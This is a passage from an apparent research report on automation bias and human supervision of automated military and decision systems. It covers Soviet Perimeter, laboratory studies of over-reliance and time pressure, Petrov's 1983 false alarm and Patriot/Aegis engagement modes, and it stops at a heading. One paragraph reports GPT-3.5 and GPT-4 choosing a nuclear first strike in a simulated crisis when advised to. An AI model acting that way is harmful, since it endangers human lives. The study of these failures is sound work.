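The Soviet Union faced this problem long before machine learning. In the 1970s its engineers began work on Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand", a system meant to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. Much of the evidence comes from *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a Pentagon-sponsored collection of interviews with former officials. Many of the interviews were recorded only in notes. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said he had firmly believed the United States was willing and able to strike first.

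By Korobushin's figures, satellites could detect a launch about 30 minutes before impact, but the Soviets didn't treat an attack as confirmed until radar picked it up, about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. Less than three minutes remained if the leaders took ten minutes to decide, the order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles took a minute to get ready. He considered this more than enough.

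Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that well-informed Soviet leaders did not believe their forces could absorb an attack and respond effectively. He said the basic posture was therefore to strike first. But Andrian Danilevich, a general who had advised the chiefs of the General Staff, denied that the staff had ever seriously considered a first strike.

In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) used a test on 13 November 1984 and interviews with Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter to reconstruct how it worked. The General Staff first sent a radio station near Moscow a message that contained part of the codes for unlocking nuclear missiles and authorized the station to act without further orders. In a war, the station's equipment would then monitor for a loss of contact with the General Staff and for nuclear explosions nearby. If it detected both,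 it would form a launch order and transmit it to command rockets up to 600 miles away. Those rockets would fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and signal the nuclear missiles to launch, without involving the local crews. In the test, one command rocket relayed the order to one missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to Kamchatka.

The sensing and the launching were thus highly automated. The accounts disagree about who or what made the decision in between:

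- Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic.
- Korobushin said that light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger the system and that nobody needed to push a button.
- Surikov said that he had designed that sensor trigger but that Marshal Akhromeev had rejected it, on the advice of Korobushin himself.
- Danilevich told Hines and colleagues that the command rockets existed, but that the idea of full automation was dropped because it could start a nuclear war by accident.

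West Hawaii Today (2012) adds that Valery Yarynich, a Soviet specialist in nuclear command, visited Perimeter's bunkers in the early 1980s, where a handful of duty officers might have had to decide whether to retaliate. The accounts fit together best if the Soviets built the automatic relay and left a few people to set it off. Those people may have had little room for independent judgment, because they would have been cut off from Moscow with little evidence except the system's own readings of nuclear explosions.

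Korobushin said that Perimeter was normally off and that commanders would activate it "only during a crisis". This report would call that a formal shift in an emergency. But a crisis can last a long time. Vitalii Kataev, an official in the party's defence department, recalled that his office regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. His account doesn't show that the General Staff left Perimeter active during those years, but a rule that allowed activation in a crisis would have set no clear limit on how long it could stay on.

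Perimeter may have made an early launch less likely. A leader who expects an attack to destroy any chance of retaliation has to fire on warning or not at all. If retaliation is guaranteed, the leader can wait to see whether the warning is real. This matters because warnings can be false, as one was in 1983, when the watch officer Stanislav Petrov reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Perimeter's own risk of error would then have to be weighed against the false-alarm launches it prevented, and *p* could be negative overall.

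This argument addresses the weakness that Surikov described, and it holds even if the enemy has never heard of the system, because only the leader who waits has to trust the system. There is no evidence, however, that leaders did wait because of it. Korobushin spoke of billions of roubles spent on being able to launch before the enemy's warheads arrived, so the Soviet Union evidently kept that option alongside Perimeter. Blair thought that the chance of an accidental launch was impossible to know, but that it was clearly higher in a nuclear crisis, when the system would be on.

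There were other ways to guarantee retaliation. According to Blair, the United States relied more on pre-delegation, which gave commanders authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. A person still made the decision, but more people had the power to start a nuclear strike, and Blair wanted that authority revoked. Danilevich preferred to protect the weapons. Mobile missiles and submarines were very hard to destroy, he said, and Soviet planners thought a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to inflict unacceptable damage.

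## What do experiments show about people who rely on automated advice?

The risk of handing more work to machines depends partly on whether the people supervising them catch their mistakes. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s, usually by giving people an automated aid that is right most of the time and recording what they do when it is wrong. People miss many of the errors, including some they could have caught by glancing at another instrument. They also ignore good advice, sometimes in the same experiment.

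### Students, pilots and a targeting task

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran one of the founding experiments, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Eighty students flew a very simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to track a moving target, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half also had a computer aid that announced each event and what to press. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

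Skitka's final report to NASA appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Students faced 100 events over eight flights. In six events, the aid gave no prompt when the student should have responded, and in another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that lacked a prompt, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

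Yet the group with the aid did better overall. The report's averages break down like this, with the last figure for the unaided group worked out by subtraction:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 in which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 in which the aid stayed silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 in which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

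With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. That is a net benefit if all errors are equally bad, but the students were better off without the aid if an error on one of those 12 events does more than about 1.8 times the harm of a miss on an ordinary event.

The students scored 88.7, and the aid would have scored 88 if it had pressed the buttons itself, so their supervision added less than one correct response in a hundred. They corrected between five and six of the aid's 12 failures but responded wrongly to about five of its 88 correct prompts.

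Professional pilots made the same kind of error as students working for course credit, who had little reason to care. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

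Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman used a more military task in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Eighteen participants had to match enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. One version of the software only organised the information needed for the choice. Three others recommended pairings and left the participant varying amounts of choice. The software was right either 60% or 80% of the time.

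Correct automation made decisions faster. When the 80% reliable software was wrong, accuracy fell more with the versions that recommended an attack than with the version that only organised information. With the 60% reliable software, errors reduced accuracy with both kinds. A recommendation lets people skip comparing the options, whereas people who get only the distances between units still have to compare them and may notice an error while doing so. The sample was only eighteen people, so the pattern matters mainly because it also appears elsewhere.

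### What happens when more of the task is automated

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) looked for that pattern in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within one of the four functions described earlier, or if it took over a later function, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. For each experiment, they calculated rank correlations between the degree of automation and several outcomes. A correlation of 1 means the outcome always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

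With more automation, routine performance improved (average correlation 0.51), but performance after the automation broke down got worse (−0.34). Onnasch and colleagues call this the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree has farther to fall. Situation awareness, meaning people's grasp of what was happening, also declined (−0.29). Workload fell somewhat, but the evidence for that was weaker.

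The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In the air-defence battery, that is the step from labelling a track hostile to proposing which track to shoot at. Rovira's experiment found the same boundary, but it is one of the 18 experiments, so it doesn't confirm the result independently.

A "breakdown" in this analysis means that the software stopped and the person had to do the task by hand, so the result is more relevant to a battery crew returning to manual control than to a crew receiving a wrong label. The results of the individual experiments also vary. Some showed no trade-off, and in one, people coped best with a medium level of automation.

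Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that data like these can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. If they are right, the average of 18 experiments is a reason to test a real crew on its real equipment, but it can't predict how much worse that crew will do.

### Shortcuts, attention and shared responsibility

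Researchers have proposed three main explanations for over-reliance. The simplest is that people use the machine's advice as a shortcut. Skitka and her colleagues argued that most people take the route that needs the least thought, and following an instruction on a screen is easier than interpreting four gauges. Aviation Today adds that people may treat a computer as an authority, or doubt themselves before they doubt the machine. A pilot who has fallen behind events may assume that a warning reflects something he missed.

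People who use automated advice as a shortcut can go wrong in several ways. They may never check the other instruments, they may look at a contradictory reading without taking it in, or they may notice the disagreement and trust the machine instead. These failures need different remedies, since making the reading larger might help someone who didn't look but not someone who saw it and dismissed it.

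Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argue in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both arise largely because people shift attention away from the automated task, often towards another task. An earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) supports this. Participants flew a simulator by hand while software monitored the engine instruments and sometimes failed. They caught far fewer failures when the software's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring the instruments was their only job, they caught nearly all the failures.

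Competing tasks can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (2017), David Lyell and Enrico Coiera compared human factors research with health care research and found over-reliance in clinicians who had only one task. They suggest that checking can itself be demanding enough to put people off. Verifying a gauge warning takes one look, but verifying a diagnosis may mean combining a patient's history, symptoms and test results. Skitka's results also fit poorly with the attention explanation. Students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it, so any attention they saved did not improve their performance on the task that needed it most.

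The third explanation is that people feel less responsible when a machine shares the job, much as they tend to put in less effort in a group. In Skitka's report, students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (roughly 0.6 or higher). But the students reported this feeling after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight.

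A second study in the same report tested whether another person would help. It compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, all using an aid that failed to flag six events and gave six wrong instructions. Overall, they missed 31% of the unflagged events. If one person misses 31%, two people watching independently should both miss only about 10%. Yet the pairs did no better than the students working alone on either kind of error. Shared responsibility could explain this, but so could divided attention, because the second student also had multiplication problems to solve. Either way, requiring a second person's approval doesn't ensure a second check.

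### Why a better system can let more errors through

Each correct answer from a machine makes the next check look less worthwhile, especially if checking is hard work. The operator may therefore check less as the machine improves, and catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. Whether more errors get through in total depends on whether the fall in wrong labels outweighs the fall in checking. Here is an invented example with 1,000 labels:

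| Accuracy | Wrong labels | Share caught | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 95% | 50 | 30% | 35 |
| 99% | 10 | None | 10 |

Moving from 90% to 95% accuracy halves the number of wrong labels, but 15 more of them get past the operator. At 99%, fewer errors would get through than at 90% even if the operator caught none. For the same number of labels, a more accurate system can let more errors through only if it makes more errors in total than the old system let through, which in this case was 20.

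That limit disappears if people use the better system more. An army that trusts software with 99% accuracy might apply it to 3,000 tracks instead of 1,000, and 30 errors would get through if nobody checked. The army might also get more useful work done in the same period, so the change isn't necessarily a mistake even if it leads to more errors.

Operators also have trouble learning how accurate a system is. Someone who checks 100 labels and finds no errors might reasonably trust the system, but a system that is wrong 3% of the time would pass that check about once in 20 attempts. Someone who doesn't check learns even less, because errors they never notice look like successes, and they won't become more cautious with experience unless they find out about the failures.

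### When is it sensible not to check?

Suppose acting on a wrong label does 100 points of harm, and a check catches 80% of wrong labels. The benefit of a check is the chance that the system is wrong, times the chance that the check finds the error, times the harm avoided. If the system is 90% accurate, the benefit is 0.10 × 0.8 × 100, or 8 points. If it is 99% accurate, the benefit is 0.01 × 0.8 × 100, or 0.8 points, a tenth as much.

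If checking a label takes attention that would be worth two points elsewhere, it is worthwhile at 90% accuracy but not at 99%. The break-even point is 97.5%. Checking can also do harm. If the operator mistakenly rejects 2% of correct labels, and each mistake also loses 100 points because an attacker gets through, the average loss at 99% accuracy is about two points per label. That is more than checking saves, so the operator shouldn't check even if it takes no effort.

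Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected to much of this research because a missed failure doesn't prove that an operator was complacent. Even a sensible operator checks a reliable system only occasionally, and will sometimes miss a failure that happens between checks. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often the operator should have checked and then show that the operator checked less often. Many experiments counted missed failures without working out that standard.

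The objection is strong for routine monitoring, but it justifies less neglect when the stakes are high. If a wrong label could bring down an airliner, and the loss is 1,000 points instead of 100, a check at 99% accuracy is worth 8 points again. Whether skipping a check is rational also depends on whose losses count. An operator who has to do the checking but suffers none of the harm may be rational to skip a check that the army, or the passengers, would want.

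One good sign of bias is that people skip a check that takes almost no effort. Skitka's students needed only to glance at a gauge they knew to be accurate, and not looking did not measurably improve the aided group's tracking. On average, the students also underestimated the aid, thinking it gave correct instructions 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. If it had been right only 82% of the time, a glance would have been three times as likely to catch an error. Moray could still reply that students with nothing at stake had no reason to make the effort.

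The pilots are harder to excuse because they broke a rule they themselves endorsed. If an operator barely changed how often they checked the system when it got worse or the stakes went up, that would also be evidence of bias. Researchers can measure checking directly with eye-tracking and logs of which readings people open, and can see whether someone looked at the contrary evidence before ignoring it.

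Experiments on reading medical images avoid the problem of divided attention, because examining the image is the person's only task. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Wrong suggestions sharply reduced accuracy at every level of experience. Very experienced radiologists got about 82% of cases right when the suggestion was correct and about 46% when it was wrong. That drop is hard to attribute to inattention, though some of it may be reasonable, since a reader with good grounds to trust a system should move towards its answer in a doubtful case.

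It is less certain how far these results apply to current AI at work. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and noted that research on modern AI-driven workplaces remains limited. A cockpit aid gives a short instruction, while a newer system may also explain its advice. A fluent explanation could make an error either easier to spot or easier to believe.

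### People also ignore good advice

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. People who had watched the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. A visible failure tends to change how much people rely on a system more than a run of successes does. An operator may therefore trust a system too much until its first obvious mistake and too little afterwards, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

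Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky ran a fact-checking experiment, published in 2026, in which online participants judged whether statements were true, sometimes with an AI prediction to help them. Participants moved towards the AI's prediction less than they should have, and they also put in less effort of their own when the AI was confident.

These results are compatible because the weight someone gives to advice is separate from the effort they put into finding their own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the under-use more to people's overconfidence in their own judgment than to a low opinion of the AI. In a made-up case, the AI gives a 90% chance that a statement is true, but a participant has a hunch that it is false, and such hunches are right 60% of the time. If the AI and the hunch are independent, the chance that the statement is true is still about 86%.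 A participant who believes the hunch is right 85% of the time will put the chance at only 61%. The participant could make this mistake while fully accepting the AI's accuracy figure and after spending only two seconds on the hunch.

This complicates the usual advice to keep a person involved. A hurried reviewer might approve most of what the machine proposes, then overrule it now and then on a weak impression, which could do more harm than good. Telling such a reviewer to trust the machine less would worsen the mistaken overruling, and telling them to trust it more might not make them examine the evidence more closely.

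Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the best policy in their experiment was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. Most of the gain came from automating the confident cases, and showing people the prediction added very little. This is serious evidence for more automation, at least where the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

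In air defence, that condition may be the first to fail. An enemy that learns what the software looks for can alter a drone's flight path or radar signature to fool it, whereas nobody alters fact-checkers' statements for that purpose. The software might then report the same confidence as before while being wrong much more often. If people received only the uncertain cases, they would not review those errors.

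## Do time pressure and danger make over-reliance worse?

A common claim is that people rely more on machines when they are rushed or afraid. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) gives the usual reasoning, which is that stress and competing tasks leave people less attention for judging whether a system deserves trust, so they go by intuition and may rely on it inappropriately. If so, people supervising an automatic weapon will do it worst during the periods when it fires most.

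Experiments support part of the claim that time pressure and danger make over-reliance worse. Time limits often make people worse at a task, and in some studies they made people depend more on an automated aid. But someone who has become worse at a task often should depend more on a good aid, so a rise in reliance isn't always a rise in over-reliance. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) called how people respond to AI help under time pressure an open question. There is even less evidence about danger, because researchers can't expose volunteers to a real risk of death.

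### Drone targets and airport luggage

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, asked people to detect targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. People under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid, which improved results when the aid was highly reliable, but time pressure made results worse when the aid was unreliable.

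Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found that time pressure did not improve performance in a luggage-screening task. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image, either alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. In the first experiment, the aid gave advice before participants inspected the image, and the shorter limit hurt performance with or without an aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection, and the shorter limit hurt only participants without an aid.

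Later papers disagree about what this study showed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that time pressure reduces reliance, and contrasts it with an earlier paper from Rice's group, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008). *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) cites the same study as evidence of over-reliance, because participants agreed with many wrong recommendations. Both could be right, since a person can accept many wrong recommendations and still reject too many correct ones. Rieger and Manzey report that people and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone, which suggests that people often overruled it when they shouldn't have.

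The results may differ because the tasks differed. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds per bag and had them uncover each X-ray piece by piece with a mouse. Accuracy was 90.4% with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5, but the 5-second group depended on the aid no more than the 10-second group. Rieger and colleagues point out that Rice's time limits were much harsher and may have forced people to depend on the aid. Their aid was only 85% reliable, and people were slightly more accurate without it (88.3% against 86.3%), so it made sense not to depend on it much.

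The difficulty of checking seems to matter too. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* found that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid, while rushed people followed it and did at least as well as the aid alone. But time pressure helped only when the target was hard to find, since even a rushed person can check for a target that is easy to see. The aid's reliability may also affect how much people look for themselves. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey (2024) found that people with a highly reliable aid searched less under time pressure in a simulated medical search task.

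Rieger and Manzey's two experiments also suggest that an aid should give its advice after the person has looked. The order may have mattered because someone who already has an opinion can compare it with the advice, but the experiments don't prove this. Forming an opinion first takes time, and the battery operator with two seconds per decision could hardly do so before reading the software's label.

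### When should a rushed person defer more?

Suppose a person and an aid answer the same yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent. The person is right with probability *h* and the aid with probability *a*. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the aid is *a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]. The table gives that chance for a person who is right 90% or 84% of the time, roughly the average accuracy of Rieger and colleagues' participants when they had 10 and 5 seconds, respectively.

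| Aid's accuracy | Person is right 90% of the time | Person is right 84% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 68% | 78% |
| 85% | 39% | 52% |
| 60% | 14% | 22% |

With the 95% aid, the person should defer whether or not they are rushed. If people overrule such an aid when they have time and follow it when they don't, time pressure has moved them towards the better policy. This is consistent with Rice and colleagues' findings for reliable aids. With the 85% aid, a person with enough time should trust their own answer, and a rushed person would do about equally well either way, so Rieger and colleagues' participants had little to gain from deferring.

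Deferring to the 60% aid is a mistake at either speed, so any extra dependence on an aid like this is over-reliance. That extra dependence may explain why time pressure hurt results with Rice's unreliable aid, but haste alone could also have lowered those scores.

This assumes the person knows both accuracy figures. A crew in the first week of a war may know neither, because the enemy may fly aircraft and use jamming that the crew never faced in training.

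### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 people who work in pathology, just over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

The study counted automation bias only when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing and the expert moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it (about 7% each), so there was no sign that rushed experts gave up correct answers more often.

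However, they did move closer to the AI's estimates. On the study's scale, 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate completely. A pathologist who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. The average score rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small increase but one that chance alone would rarely produce.

Rosbach and colleagues also argue that time pressure made automation bias more severe. When people abandoned a correct answer, their new estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But each average comes from only 19 cases, and the errors varied widely, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

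The AI still improved performance overall. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Experts who used the AI under a countdown made smaller errors on average than experts who had no time limit and no AI. Since the experts' unaided estimates got worse under the countdown, giving the AI a little more weight was probably sensible. The countdown was also artificial. In a real laboratory, as Rosbach and colleagues note, time pressure usually comes from a backlog of cases, which can wear people down over a whole shift.

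### Military tasks against the clock

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had 16 people, mostly from MIT, assign Tomahawk cruise missiles to missions. The participants had five minutes and could ask software to propose a plan. In one of the two scenarios, new orders reversed the missions' priorities with 90 seconds left.

The odds of a participant using the software were about twice as high in the rushed scenario, although with so few people the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.4. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the software when the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The best score in the rushed scenario came from someone who trusted the software, accepted most of its plan and then changed two assignments. Time pressure can lead some people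 to use automation more and others to fail to use it when they need it.

The study recorded how often people used the software, but not whether they missed its mistakes. Tatasciore and Loft came closer to testing that in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. According to Salatino and colleagues' summary, they detected fewer errors in the advice when they had only 12 seconds. This is the most direct support for the claim from a military-style task.

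Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a simulated drone strike, with or without AI advice. The researchers expected time pressure to cause over-reliance, but they reported no effect of either the time limit or the AI on how often participants attacked. Over-reliance could still have occurred, because the attack rate would stay the same if wrong advice led to some unjustified strikes and prevented a similar number of justified ones.

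Participants felt slightly less responsible when they had AI advice and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 69 with AI advice and 75 without it, and 71 with the 4-second limit and 73 with the longer one. Among Skitka's students, those who felt less responsible tended to make more errors, but the cadet study didn't test that link.

### A robot in the smoke

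In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) tested people in conditions closer to real danger. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, guiding half of them badly on the way. Then a fire alarm sounded and artificial smoke filled the hallway. When the participants came out, the robot pointed them towards an exit they hadn't used before, although they could have left the way they came in. All 26 followed the robot, including those it had just guided badly.

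In a small follow-up, the robot directed six other people towards a dark room with furniture blocking most of the doorway. Two went in, two stayed beside the robot until an experimenter fetched them, and two left by the entrance they knew.

These results show that people will follow a machine in an apparent emergency soon after it has failed. They don't show that fear was the cause, because the study had no comparison group that faced the same choice without smoke or an alarm. Following the robot to an unfamiliar exit could also be reasonable for someone who doesn't know where the fire is and assumes the building's managers put the robot there to help. Entering a blocked, dark room is much harder to justify, but only two people did so. Some participants may have guessed the fire was staged.

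### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) simulated decisions about drone strikes. Participants saw a quick series of aerial images with symbols that marked people as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol, had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian, and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer. To make the task feel serious, the experimenters first showed them pictures of civilians and of the devastation a strike can cause.

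The first experiment had 135 participants and the second, run online, had 423. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in about 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their initial answers had been right about 70% of the time. A person whose initial answers are right 70% of the time and who reverses 60% of disputed answers ends up right in 46% of the disputes, slightly worse than guessing.

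The participants didn't know that the advice was random, although the experimenters had told them it could be wrong. Deferring to the robot would have been the better policy if it had been right more than 70% of the time, but they were wrong to assume such accuracy without evidence. They also couldn't check the advice, because the marked image was gone. An operator who can repeat an identification query or call another unit has a way to check, as long as there is time.

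The experiment had no low-stakes version of the task, so we can't tell from it whether the thought of killing someone made people more willing to defer. The participants were also in no danger, and nobody would die if they were wrong.

### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later attributed the warning to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

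In interviews years later, Petrov said he had not been certain, but he gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He knew the satellite system was new and didn't fully trust it. Staff watching the satellite's optical images could not see a missile. Ground radar had not confirmed an attack either, though in the first minutes any missiles would still have been below the radar's horizon.

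His judgment is defensible even without those details. Suppose that in a tense year the chance of an attack is one in 100 and the chance of a false alarm is one in ten. Even if the system never misses a real attack, an alarm would be about ten times as likely to be false as true.

Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report it, and he had no authority to launch missiles. Popular accounts often say that he prevented a nuclear war, but nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported a real attack. They might have waited for radar confirmation, which was the usual Soviet practice by Korobushin's account.

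One case is weak evidence of how people usually behave. We remember Petrov because he was right. An officer who passed on a false warning that radar then disproved would probably be much less famous. Petrov also distrusted the system partly because it was new, and an officer who had used it for ten years without a false alarm might have believed it. His argument about the number of missiles would have misled him if the United States had really launched only five.

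### An experiment modelled on his decision

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* describes a survey experiment on a similar dilemma. The results are preliminary, because the work is an undergraduate thesis that Tao summarised on an online forum before seeking journal publication.

The 113 participants read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to look at 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what had happened. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly mild, but participants with an AI adviser saw it report a 67% chance of attack and recommend a strike. Tao had written the AI's output in advance.

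| Group | Share that launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI adviser | 8.8% |
| AI had been reliable in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
| AI had given one clearly wrong warning earlier | 9.1% |

The percentages match 3 people out of 34, 11 out of 35 and 4 out of 44. The main result depends on about eight extra people choosing to launch. A rough calculation puts the true gap between the first two groups at 5 to 41 percentage points. The AI's advice probably had an effect, but the size of that effect is very uncertain.

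Tao points out that 68% of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and that no group received the same advice from a person. A confident human analyst might have swayed them just as much. Everyone had the same time limit, so the experiment didn't test the effect of time pressure. Its participants chose whether to start a nuclear war, whereas Petrov only chose what to report.

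Tao recommends showing operators a serious AI failure during training, because participants who had seen one went back to launching about as rarely as those without an AI. But the final crisis tested only how participants responded to a doubtful warning. They might have learned to examine the evidence, or they might have started ignoring the AI, which would be dangerous if a later warning were real. Dietvorst's work on algorithm aversion makes the second explanation plausible.

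A second AI system might not catch the error either. Tao also gave the survey to two now-outdated language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times each per condition. Without the AI adviser, neither model launched in the final crisis. With the consistently reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of its ten runs and GPT-4 in four.

### Missing conditions of a real crisis

Tao gives reasons why over-reliance could be weaker or stronger in a real nuclear crisis. Leaders might examine the evidence more carefully because so much is at stake, and they may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But over-reliance could be stronger because they would be under more stress, might face thousands of indicators instead of 25, and could have years of good experience with the system instead of four short scenarios.

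A missile-warning crew may serve for years without a real attack or a serious false alarm, and none of these experiments reproduced that experience. In Rieger and colleagues' luggage task, half the bags contained a weapon and the aid was wrong on nine of every 60. The participants also hadn't gone weeks without proper sleep or lost friends in the previous day's attack, and no enemy was studying the aid to learn how to fool it.

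They also couldn't die by rejecting a correct warning. A battery crew that rejects a correct hostile label may be killed by the missile it let through, whereas accepting a wrong label kills the people in the other aircraft. Fear could therefore make a crew fire on a doubtful label even if it knows exactly how unreliable the software is. The log would contain the same approvals as if the crew had trusted the software too much, but training the crew to distrust the software would do little to change its behaviour.

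## What happened when air-defence crews fought with automatic systems?

Air-defence crews have supervised automatic weapons in real wars, in danger that no experiment can reproduce. In 2003 American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft after their equipment wrongly indicated missiles. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, although the ship's system apparently had the right data. The inquiries give more detail than any laboratory score, but they cover only crews that made a serious mistake, and governments have kept part of the evidence secret.

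### How crews and machines share the work

How much Patriot and Aegis do between detecting an aircraft or missile and guiding an interceptor to it depends on their settings, which Kahn and colleagues compare:

| What the machine does | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Labels tracks friendly, unknown or hostile | Automatic identification mode | Identification doctrine |
| Picks out threats, but a person fires | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine |
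| Fires on tracks that meet preset criteria unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

On Aegis, a "doctrine" is a set of rules that the crew can activate, and "SM" stands for Standard Missile, the ship's interceptor.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the engineering psychologist John Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-none. Once it is on, operators have few chances to influence an engagement. Hawley worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, and one of the contractor's engineers told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and misidentification is much more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode.

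Crews used automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to manage each engagement. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no losses, and the Army came away confident. By Hawley's account, it then shortened training and assigned less experienced people to the crews, a course he warned against in a 1992 paper. By 2002 the Army's manual made automatic engagement the default.

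Several levels of command can change how a battery fights. The Army's manual sets the default mode, and commanders in the theatre write the rules of engagement, which specify when a crew may fire. In 2003 a battalion's command post could also order launchers on or off standby, and the Air Force could withdraw a battery's permission to fire. The crew operated the battery within those orders. Aboard a ship, the captain is responsible for the decision to fire.

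### The Tornado

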